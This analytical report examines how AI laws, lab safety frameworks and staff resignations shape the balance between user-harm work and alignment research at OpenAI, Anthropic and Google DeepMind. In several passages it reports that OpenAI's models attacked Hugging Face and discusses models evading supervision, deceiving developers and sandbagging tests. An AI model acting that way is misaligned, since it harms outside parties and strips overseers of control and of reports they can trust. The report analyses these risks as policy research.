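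California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model, including how outside evaluators contributed. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Evaluators have to produce the findings, and lawyers and policy staff turn them into documents. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts the law's focus on developing powerful models with Colorado's approach, which also regulates how companies use AI in high-risk settings. SB 53 therefore creates little work for the staff who answer abuse reports.

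The law didn't cover the first serious loss-of-control incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, blamed the governor's 2024 veto of a stronger one. The law's definition of a reportable incident helps explain the gap. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and loss of control without death or injury counts only if the damage is catastrophic or the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

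Public attention then changed OpenAI's position on the law. In August 2026, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stronger law could lead every large lab to add monitoring staff, including labs that had no incident.

New York's RAISE Act also began as a broad bill and became a narrower law. The original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model acting without a user's request could count as an incident if the behavior was evidence of greater danger. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify under that definition.

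The final text, from the New York State Senate (2026), dropped all three provisions. It keeps the original 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A lab with 15 days could probably investigate during office hours, but to meet a 72-hour deadline it needs people who can start on a weekend. The final law also requires each large developer to name three contacts for questions from the government, which is more likely to create work for lawyers than for safety researchers.

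New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on the most powerful AI models, according to the AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's staffing will affect how seriously labs take the law. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, and the oversight office opened registration (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers will pay for the oversight office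 through a shared charge.

Regulators may also compete with labs for staff. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators who leave a lab to inspect it still do safety work, but they are no longer counted among the lab's staff.

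The American fines are too small to explain much hiring. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $40 billion in August 2026, so it takes in $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the AI Act, or about $1.2 billion for OpenAI. Labs probably worry more about the publicity and lawsuits that could follow a violation in California than about the fine.

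### Rules on harm to users

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users in danger to crisis services. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and take steps to keep sexual material from those users. From July 2027, they will also have to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year.

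Most of this is trust and safety or model policy work. Staff have to decide what counts as a sign of suicidal thinking, train the model to respond, check that the referrals appear, and count them. Software can do much of the counting, so the duty might take only a few people even at a company with millions of users. The law lets injured users sue, which gives companies a reason to keep the procedure working between annual reports.

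The governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, about two weeks after SB 53. Chatbots' effects on teenagers were prominent in the news at the time, but the legislature also acted on loss of control, which had not yet caused a major incident. A lab covered by both laws has to staff both kinds of work, so it is more likely to expand its safety staff than if its executives were responding only to the news.

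Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to an explicit staffing rule. Codes from Ofcom, the communications regulator, call for companies to name a person who is accountable to their top governing body for dealing with illegal content. Ofcom also expects large or higher-risk services to give moderation enough resources to meet their own targets. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million.

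The Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. It covers Grok's images when users share them on X, and Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026. A person's private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside the Act. In February 2026, the British government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, which would bring more of the labs' own moderation under the rules.

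Attorneys general can act without a new AI law. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on conditions that preserved its board safety committee's power to stop a release, but did not promise the committee any staff. A lawsuit or subpoena creates more immediate work, because lawyers, investigators and engineers have to find records and explain them. That may take the most experienced safety staff away from their usual jobs.

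These officials now look beyond injured users. On September 29, 2026, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of a formal investigation that covers the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The same office can therefore create work for a lab over both a teenager's death and an escaped agent, and the lab may need some of the same lawyers for both.

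The EU Code also combines the two kinds of harm, even though self-harm is not one of its four required risks. A lab has 10 days to report a death that its model directly or indirectly led to, and 15 days to report serious damage to someone's physical or mental health. Under the Code, labs should look for such incidents in police reports, the press and social media. A chatbot user's suicide could therefore require a report in Europe but fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical incident. Trust and safety staff would probably prepare that report, although the rule belongs to a code on systemic risk.

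### Does any rule require alignment research?

The EU Code requires labs to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. A lab whose model kept evading supervision would have to fix it, limit its use or keep it off the market. If no existing method could fix the model, the lab would have a strong commercial reason to fund alignment research. But the lab sets its own standard for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's review, and it could choose to monitor the model more closely instead of researching why it misbehaves.

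The Code encourages some alignment research more directly. It lists model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately build with a dangerous trait, as one acceptable way to test for systemic risk. Delaney and colleagues had found that companies had little commercial reason to publish such work. A lab can now give a regulator these experiments as evidence, though it can also satisfy the Code with other tests.

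SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a lab's framework to describe how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its supervision. The lab could meet that requirement with a monitoring system built by security engineers. Neither law requires the lab to find a method that would still work on a much more capable model.

Legal duties could leave alignment research more exposed to cuts than other safety work when money is short. Cutting the evaluators might leave a lab without a report it must publish, and cutting the response team might put it in breach of SB 243, but cancelling a three-year alignment project breaks no comparable rule. Legal duties could also draw researchers away from such projects. Someone who understands how models deceive their developers is well qualified to test for loss of control, and a lab that needed results within a month might borrow that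 person before hiring anyone.

The laws may still help alignment teams indirectly. If evaluators find more dangerous behavior, executives will have more evidence that existing methods don't work. A lab that hires enough evaluators to meet its legal duties can also avoid moving alignment researchers onto evaluations before a release. Whether regulation supports or crowds out alignment work depends largely on whether labs hire new staff for compliance.

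### How the labs' frameworks have changed

OpenAI's first framework tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The April 2025 version removed persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. That list also includes long-range autonomy and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

OpenAI signed the EU Code after removing persuasion from its own catastrophic-risk process. The Code covers persuasion under "harmful manipulation," which includes attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must assess that risk whether or not their own frameworks track it. This legal rule could keep people at OpenAI working on persuasion.

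In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its routine tests for new models, outside its Preparedness Framework. To be tracked under the framework, a risk must be severe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or enormous economic damage, and its effects must be sudden or impossible to remedy. Emotional reliance is unlikely to qualify, however much press coverage it gets, because it usually develops slowly and harms people one at a time.

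Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biological risk, cybersecurity and AI research by models. The company added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers didn't intend, in February 2025. That September it added harmful manipulation, a risk close to the one OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. Both companies faced much the same public debate, so attention to manipulation can't explain both decisions.

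When Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023, it covered catastrophic misuse and models that could act and copy themselves without help. In October 2024, the company set more detailed thresholds for weapons and for models that could automate AI research. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't make a model safe. Anthropic explained that change at length. Self-harm and emotional dependence never became central to the policy, although Anthropic has staff who work on both.

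The revisions show little sign that scandals over user harm pushed catastrophic risks out of the frameworks. The labs wrote these documents for catastrophic risks and mostly handled user harm elsewhere, so anyone using them to measure a lab's priorities would miss nearly all of OpenAI's work on suicide.

None of the three labs' frameworks promises a particular number of safety staff or a fixed budget. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy came closest, making a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "overseeing implementation of this policy, including the allocation of sufficient resources". OpenAI's framework has its Safety Advisory Group review evidence and advise executives, who make the decision. Google DeepMind's framework refers more vaguely to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". OpenAI made its best-known numerical pledge, on computing power for Superalignment, outside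 its framework.

### Do labs do what their frameworks promise?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%.

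These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score only 54%. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgment about, for instance, whether a vague promise deserved 25% or 50%. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. They disclosed this, but it is a reason to be cautious about G42's third-place rank.

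The frameworks' median score for measures that would provide assurance against loss of control was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. The three leading labs each scored 40% for safeguards against misuse. Companies described access limits and filters more fully than methods for controlling a model that doesn't follow instructions, for which they often offered only a research plan. This is consistent with the state of the science, since those methods haven't been invented yet. It also means that outsiders can learn little from the frameworks about how many alignment researchers a lab needs.

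Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and only Anthropic scored more than 25%. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group. But a group can give good advice without controlling any staff, so a high governance score doesn't show that evaluators have the people they need.

Stelling and colleagues warn that they assessed labs' documents, not their behavior. A lab might have strong safety practices that it hasn't written down, or it might publish excellent promises and ignore them. As an example of the second problem, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on the model's capabilities and risks, although the company's framework had committed it to sharing test results. This looks like decoupling, but the missing report doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests.

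The Midas Project, a watchdog group, makes a similar accusation against OpenAI. It argues that OpenAI released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint that September in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. If the group is right, the safety staff may have done the assessments and managers kept them private, or the lab may have had too few people to finish them. A regulator with the power to demand internal records could find out which.

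OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is evidence that written safety policies have at least some effect on what labs do. Its framework calls for halting further development of a model with critical hacking ability until suitable safeguards are ready. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that ability in Astra, it stopped some training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. The Hugging Face incident and the fear of further publicity also pushed it toward caution, so the framework may not have been decisive, but the company did take a costly step that its policy called for.

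SB 53 gives labs a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them. A lab that commits to employing 12 evaluators could break the law by employing 11, while one that commits to "appropriate" testing has much more discretion. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues still assessed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive than the new framework. A separate document for regulators could let Anthropic promise more in its own policy without making every promise legally binding, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which commitments the state can enforce.

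Between February and August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI replaced several firm commitments in its framework with things it "may" do, and removed a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. SB 53 now requires a large developer to explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. This should make withdrawn promises easier to notice, but the developer doesn't have to say how many people will gain or lose work.

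A revised framework is weak evidence that a lab has changed its staffing, because a few people can rewrite the document in a month without anyone else changing jobs. OpenAI kept investigators working on influence campaigns after it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and it retrained ChatGPT to respond better to suicidal users without changing the framework.

Staff can also change while the document stays the same. Someone who compared only the published rules would have missed the turnover in OpenAI's head of preparedness after April 2025. To connect a revision with staffing, an outsider would need to know who did the work before and after.

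## What current and former staff say

People who have worked at a lab can describe what its policies and job advertisements leave out, such as which team had to wait for computing power. Since 2024, some have done so publicly in resignation letters, essays and sworn testimony. Most of those in the table blame products, the pace of releases, revenue or competition between labs, and none blames another kind of safety work.

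| Person | Job | Date | What lost out | What gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | Preparation for future models; computing power for his team | "Shiny products" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI governance, OpenAI | August 2024 | AGI safety staff and their freedom to publish | Communications and lobbying staff |
| Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | His own research time and freedom to publish | Nothing specific |
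| Steven Adler | Safety research, OpenAI | January 2025 | Caution | The race to AGI |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | "What matters most" | Nothing specific |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research, OpenAI | February 2026 | Protection of users from manipulation | Advertising |
| Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness, OpenAI | May 2026 | Long-term safety research | Products |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining, Anthropic | September 2026 | Responsible development | The race to superintelligence |
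| David Robinson | Safety transparency, OpenAI | October 2026 | Care and planning | Fast launches |

The table covers only nine people and summarizes each essay in a few words, so it may well omit a complaint someone made about trust and safety. Most of the nine were explaining why they had left their employer, not how it divided its safety staff.

Leike, Kokotajlo, Brundage, Adler and Campbell had left OpenAI before self-harm by chatbot users became prominent in 2025. Of the staff cited here, only Sharma, Hitzig, Coxon and Robinson were still at a lab by then. The five who had left can describe what drew resources away from long-term work in 2023 and 2024, but not the effects of the later lawsuits.

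### Leike and Kokotajlo on OpenAI in 2024

Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's resignation under the headline *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. The rest of his post was more specific, saying that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and wanted the company to spend "much more of our bandwidth" preparing for its next models. *Sidebar* (2026) reproduces his list of neglected subjects, which includes security, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact as well as superalignment.

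Leike grouped together several kinds of safety work that were losing out, including monitoring and research on societal impact, which can protect people who use a product today. If he had thought that trust and safety was taking his team's resources, it would have been odd for him to ask for more monitoring.

He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute." An article in Lawfare concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That is possible, but a company can take a risk seriously and still give its computing power to a product that millions of people are using. The New Yorker later reported that Superalignment received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, which supports Leike's account of the shortage but doesn't show who got the rest.

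In a reply on X, Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do" and said OpenAI was committed to doing it.

Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that people working on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized." Fortune distinguished these researchers, who accounted for the departures, from colleagues who work to stop current models from using toxic language, writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. If only the AGI safety group shrinks, the other group becomes a larger share of safety staff without hiring anyone. For example, if each group had 30 people and 14 left the AGI safety group, the other group's share would rise from 50% to 65%.

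That would be a real change in the balance of safety work, but Kokotajlo didn't attribute it to the people who make current models safe. He suspected that many of those leaving believed, as he did, that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and wasn't ready for it. He said communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI, which had a "chilling effect." OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

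His account fits poorly with the theory that labs promote talk of extinction to distract people from present harms, since a company with that aim would presumably want its researchers to publish about extinction risk. But executives might welcome general warnings about powerful AI and still dislike a paper that describes dangers in their own plans.

### Brundage and Campbell on AGI Readiness

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage said he wanted independence, more freedom to publish, and time for research that he couldn't fit into his job. He was pleased that OpenAI was increasing its investment in safety culture, and he recommended safety jobs there to others. Commentators nonetheless often treat his resignation as another protest like Leike's. The Obsolete Newsletter interpreted it, along with the closure of the AGI Readiness team, as part of OpenAI's shift away from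 its original focus on safety.

One of his reasons for leaving involved public attention. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about every subject he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's publication rules. Still, his case suggests public attention can lead a researcher to leave a lab, even when it isn't focused on a specific harm.

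Brundage also said that his team's economic researchers moved under OpenAI's chief economist, some of its projects went to Mission Alignment, and the remaining staff joined other teams, which he didn't name. Neither the chief economist's group nor Mission Alignment handles abuse reports or suicidal users, though some of the remaining staff could have joined a team that does.

As an adviser to OpenAI's executives and board, Brundage probably saw more of the company than most people in the table. He wrote that no lab was ready for AGI. He also argued that AI companies in general, not OpenAI specifically, cut corners on preventing both present harms, such as biased or invented answers, and future catastrophes, partly because each company expects its competitors to do the same.

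Some kinds of safety work may lose out more than others. Brundage thought commercial incentives encouraged some safety work, but were least reliable for risks that are unfamiliar, spread across many people, or unlikely and enormous. A lab that followed those incentives would tend to fix a chatbot's embarrassing answers before it studied loss of control. Alignment work could then fall behind even if no manager decided to take staff from it.

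Rosie Campbell, who worked on the same team, testified on May 7, 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The company had been "very research-focused" when she joined but gradually became "more like a product-focused organization," according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. When OpenAI closed her team, its members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell didn't see any that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). About half the team left, according to an account of the trial on the website Sarkari Forms.

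A lab can lose long-term safety staff without firing them or forcing them into other work, by closing their team and offering them a choice of jobs. The people who care most about the old work then leave, though a spokesperson could truthfully say that the company had offered everyone a place.

Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed a lot of computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." But five days later, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money the company needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both could be partly right. Revenue from ChatGPT could pay for alignment researchers a charity could never have afforded, while competition to improve ChatGPT determined what most of the company worked on.

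Lawyers for Musk, who owns a competitor of OpenAI, chose Campbell as a witness. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict doesn't settle whether her description was accurate. The judge had warned the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

### Advertising, competition and the pace of launches

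Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who joined OpenAI in 2024, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay in February 2026. She had "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising and worried that ChatGPT could manipulate its users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). She was concerned about people using the product now, and she blamed the way OpenAI planned to make money. She didn't think fear of extinction was diverting help from those users, though critics of the alignment field might have expected her to.

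Advertising could also change the balance of safety work. If OpenAI came to depend on ads, advertisers would probably ask for the same brand safety they wanted from social media companies, which requires classifiers and moderators. The revenue Hitzig distrusted might then pay for a larger trust and safety team, but also give OpenAI a reason to keep people chatting for longer.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research for Safeguards, the team that handles misuse and user harm, resigned from Anthropic the same week. If public attention to user harm had given that work more influence, he would probably have noticed. Instead, he wrote in his letter that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most," as quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). The letter is weak evidence about how Anthropic divides its staff, because he didn't specify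 why he was leaving and had seen the same pressures in himself and in society as a whole.

*Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, called the global race toward AGI a "very risky gamble." He was criticizing how fast every lab was moving, so his comment is hard to apply to staffing at any one of them.

Jacob Coxon, who was never on a safety team, made a similar complaint. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, during three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the labs were under, because researchers who see the dangers carry on in the belief that a competitor would move faster if they stopped.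 He didn't call the work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. If Coxon is right, moving 50 people from user protection to alignment would do much less good than slowing down.

David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, published in October 2026, bears more directly on how safety staff spend their time. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). So he was there throughout 2025, when the company was responding to lawsuits over suicides, and he also had to deal with each new model. He blamed the pace of work, saying OpenAI fails to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next."

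Robinson also criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment (releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards). He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures," and that these are growing as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

His criticism describes one way crowding out could happen. A lab that waits for failures will assign people to work on harms that have already occurred, which are also the ones most likely to be in the news. Harms that haven't happened yet get whatever time is left. However, Robinson's example was the Hugging Face attack, and after a failure like that, a lab using this method would move people to monitoring and alignment.

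Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the former staffer wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Backup systems need staff before anything has gone wrong. A lab run on this principle would assign people according to a list of possible accidents, including ones no newspaper had covered.

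OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so that week, shelving a launch of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that OpenAI was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These measures are sensible, but they mostly address the kind of failure that had made news that summer, so the reply does little to rebut Robinson's point about waiting for problems.

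### What "products" might include

When staff complain that products crowd out their research, some of the crowding out could come from other safety work. OpenAI both improved a product and protected its users when it retrained ChatGPT to respond better to suicidal users. An alignment researcher whose experiments had to wait that month might have noticed only that ChatGPT came first, and complained about products even if the computers were being used to prevent suicides.

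This doesn't affect Leike's complaint much, because he left more than a year before that project. It matters more for reports from late 2025 that OpenAI had moved resources from exploratory research to ChatGPT.

OpenAI argues that the distinction between current products and future models is misleading. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's explanation of how its views changed. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, so it thought the only useful preparation was to practice for that moment. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and believes people can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. On this view, an alignment researcher who spends a month on ChatGPT may still be doing alignment research.

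The disagreement is about how much of that learning carries over. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's Alignment and Superalignment teams, said their goal was to prepare for systems smarter than the people who build and supervise them. He expected these systems to bring new problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Researchers who work on a chatbot's answers to people in distress probably learn little about catching a model that understands a test and hides what it is doing.

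OpenAI learned about loss of control from the models that attacked Hugging Face, and it used the lessons in training. But it learned them only after Hugging Face had been attacked, and a more capable system might do irreparable damage.

### Staff who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made the strongest statement of anyone still at a lab. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

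Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger, but one stayed and the other left the industry, so a resignation is a poor measure of how worried someone is. Hubinger was also describing a gap in scientific knowledge. A larger team might close it sooner, but a lab can't close it just by hiring.

Joshua Achiam has spoken both as an OpenAI employee and as a former one. In February 2026, when OpenAI dissolved the Mission Alignment team he led, he said its research was "wrapping up," according to Tech Brew (2026). On that account, the team's seven members moved because their project was nearly finished. In May he testified for OpenAI at Musk's trial. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) lists him among several witnesses who disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments.

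Achiam left in July. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he criticized OpenAI that October for disclosing too little about why it had dismissed three members of its safety team. These positions are compatible, since a company can keep its safety commitments and still handle a dismissal badly. But he may also have felt freer to criticize OpenAI after leaving, and anyone who testified while employed there may have felt less free to do so.

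In a July 2026 memo about merging OpenAI's safety and research teams, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because the company was training and releasing models faster. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, published in the newsletter aidatumpoint, quoted the passage. Chen has no obvious reason to exaggerate the strain on safety staff. He and Robinson disagreed about whether the company was coping with the pressure, but they agreed on its cause. Because one is a manager and the other a critic, their agreement is better evidence for the effect of release speed than either statement alone.

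Constantin noted that staff at several top labs had warned about catastrophic risks from AI in the weeks before Robinson's essay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had backed the plan. OpenAI also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. A slowdown would give every kind of safety work more time, but it wouldn't determine how a lab divides its staff among them.

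If a lab kept its strongest models internal because it thought them too dangerous to release, the division of safety work would probably change. A model with no outside users generates no abuse reports and can't encourage a teenager's suicide, but it can still write code, run experiments and try to get around its supervisors. The lab would need more people for monitoring and alignment, and fewer new moderators, regardless of which harms were in the news.

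### Why these accounts are incomplete

People who leave a lab aren't a random sample of its staff. Suppose that 10 of a lab's 100 alignment researchers think their team is short of computing power, and the other 90 are satisfied. If five of the 10 resign and explain why, and nobody else speaks publicly, outsiders will hear only about a shortage and may overestimate how many researchers see one. Outsiders will underestimate the problem if 60 researchers have the same complaint but 55 of them keep quiet to protect their jobs.

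Contracts have also restricted what people could say. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a Vox report, OpenAI's exit documents contained non-disparagement clauses that could cost departing employees their equity. After a public backlash in May 2024, Altman acknowledged the problem and promised to change the documents. Some people who left before then may have said less than they knew. Ordinary confidentiality rules probably still prevent former staff from publishing a team's headcount or its share of the company's computing power. These figures would be far more useful than more descriptions of the team's culture.

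Money can encourage or discourage criticism. 凤凰网 reported that after Robinson's essay appeared, one commenter demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Others joked that people find their morals once they no longer need to work. Wealth makes it easier to speak out, but it doesn't make the criticism false. Someone who still holds shares has a financial reason to soften a complaint.

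Even a candid employee usually sees only part of a company. A researcher who used to get chips the same afternoon and now waits three days knows that something has changed, but may not know whether the chips went to a product team, a monitoring system, or 20 new colleagues in alignment. Robinson saw the launches and Coxon saw pretraining, but neither would necessarily have learned on the job how many moderators the company was hiring.

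Memory and reporting add smaller errors. According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to close Superalignment, but the company had dissolved that team in May of that year. Either she or the reporter may have conflated two events. An error of a few months would matter to researchers trying to match staffing changes to particular scandals.

The three dismissals that Achiam criticized shouldn't count as evidence of how labs divide their safety staff, because the dispute was over sensitive information, not which kind of safety work deserved more people.

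A lawyer could get much better testimony by asking a manager which staff moved between teams, when, and on whose orders. Musk's lawyers had little reason to ask, because their case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. The families suing over suicides and the Tumbler Ridge shooting have more to gain from asking. If they can show how many people worked on self-harm or violent threats before and after each death, they can argue that OpenAI could have acted sooner.
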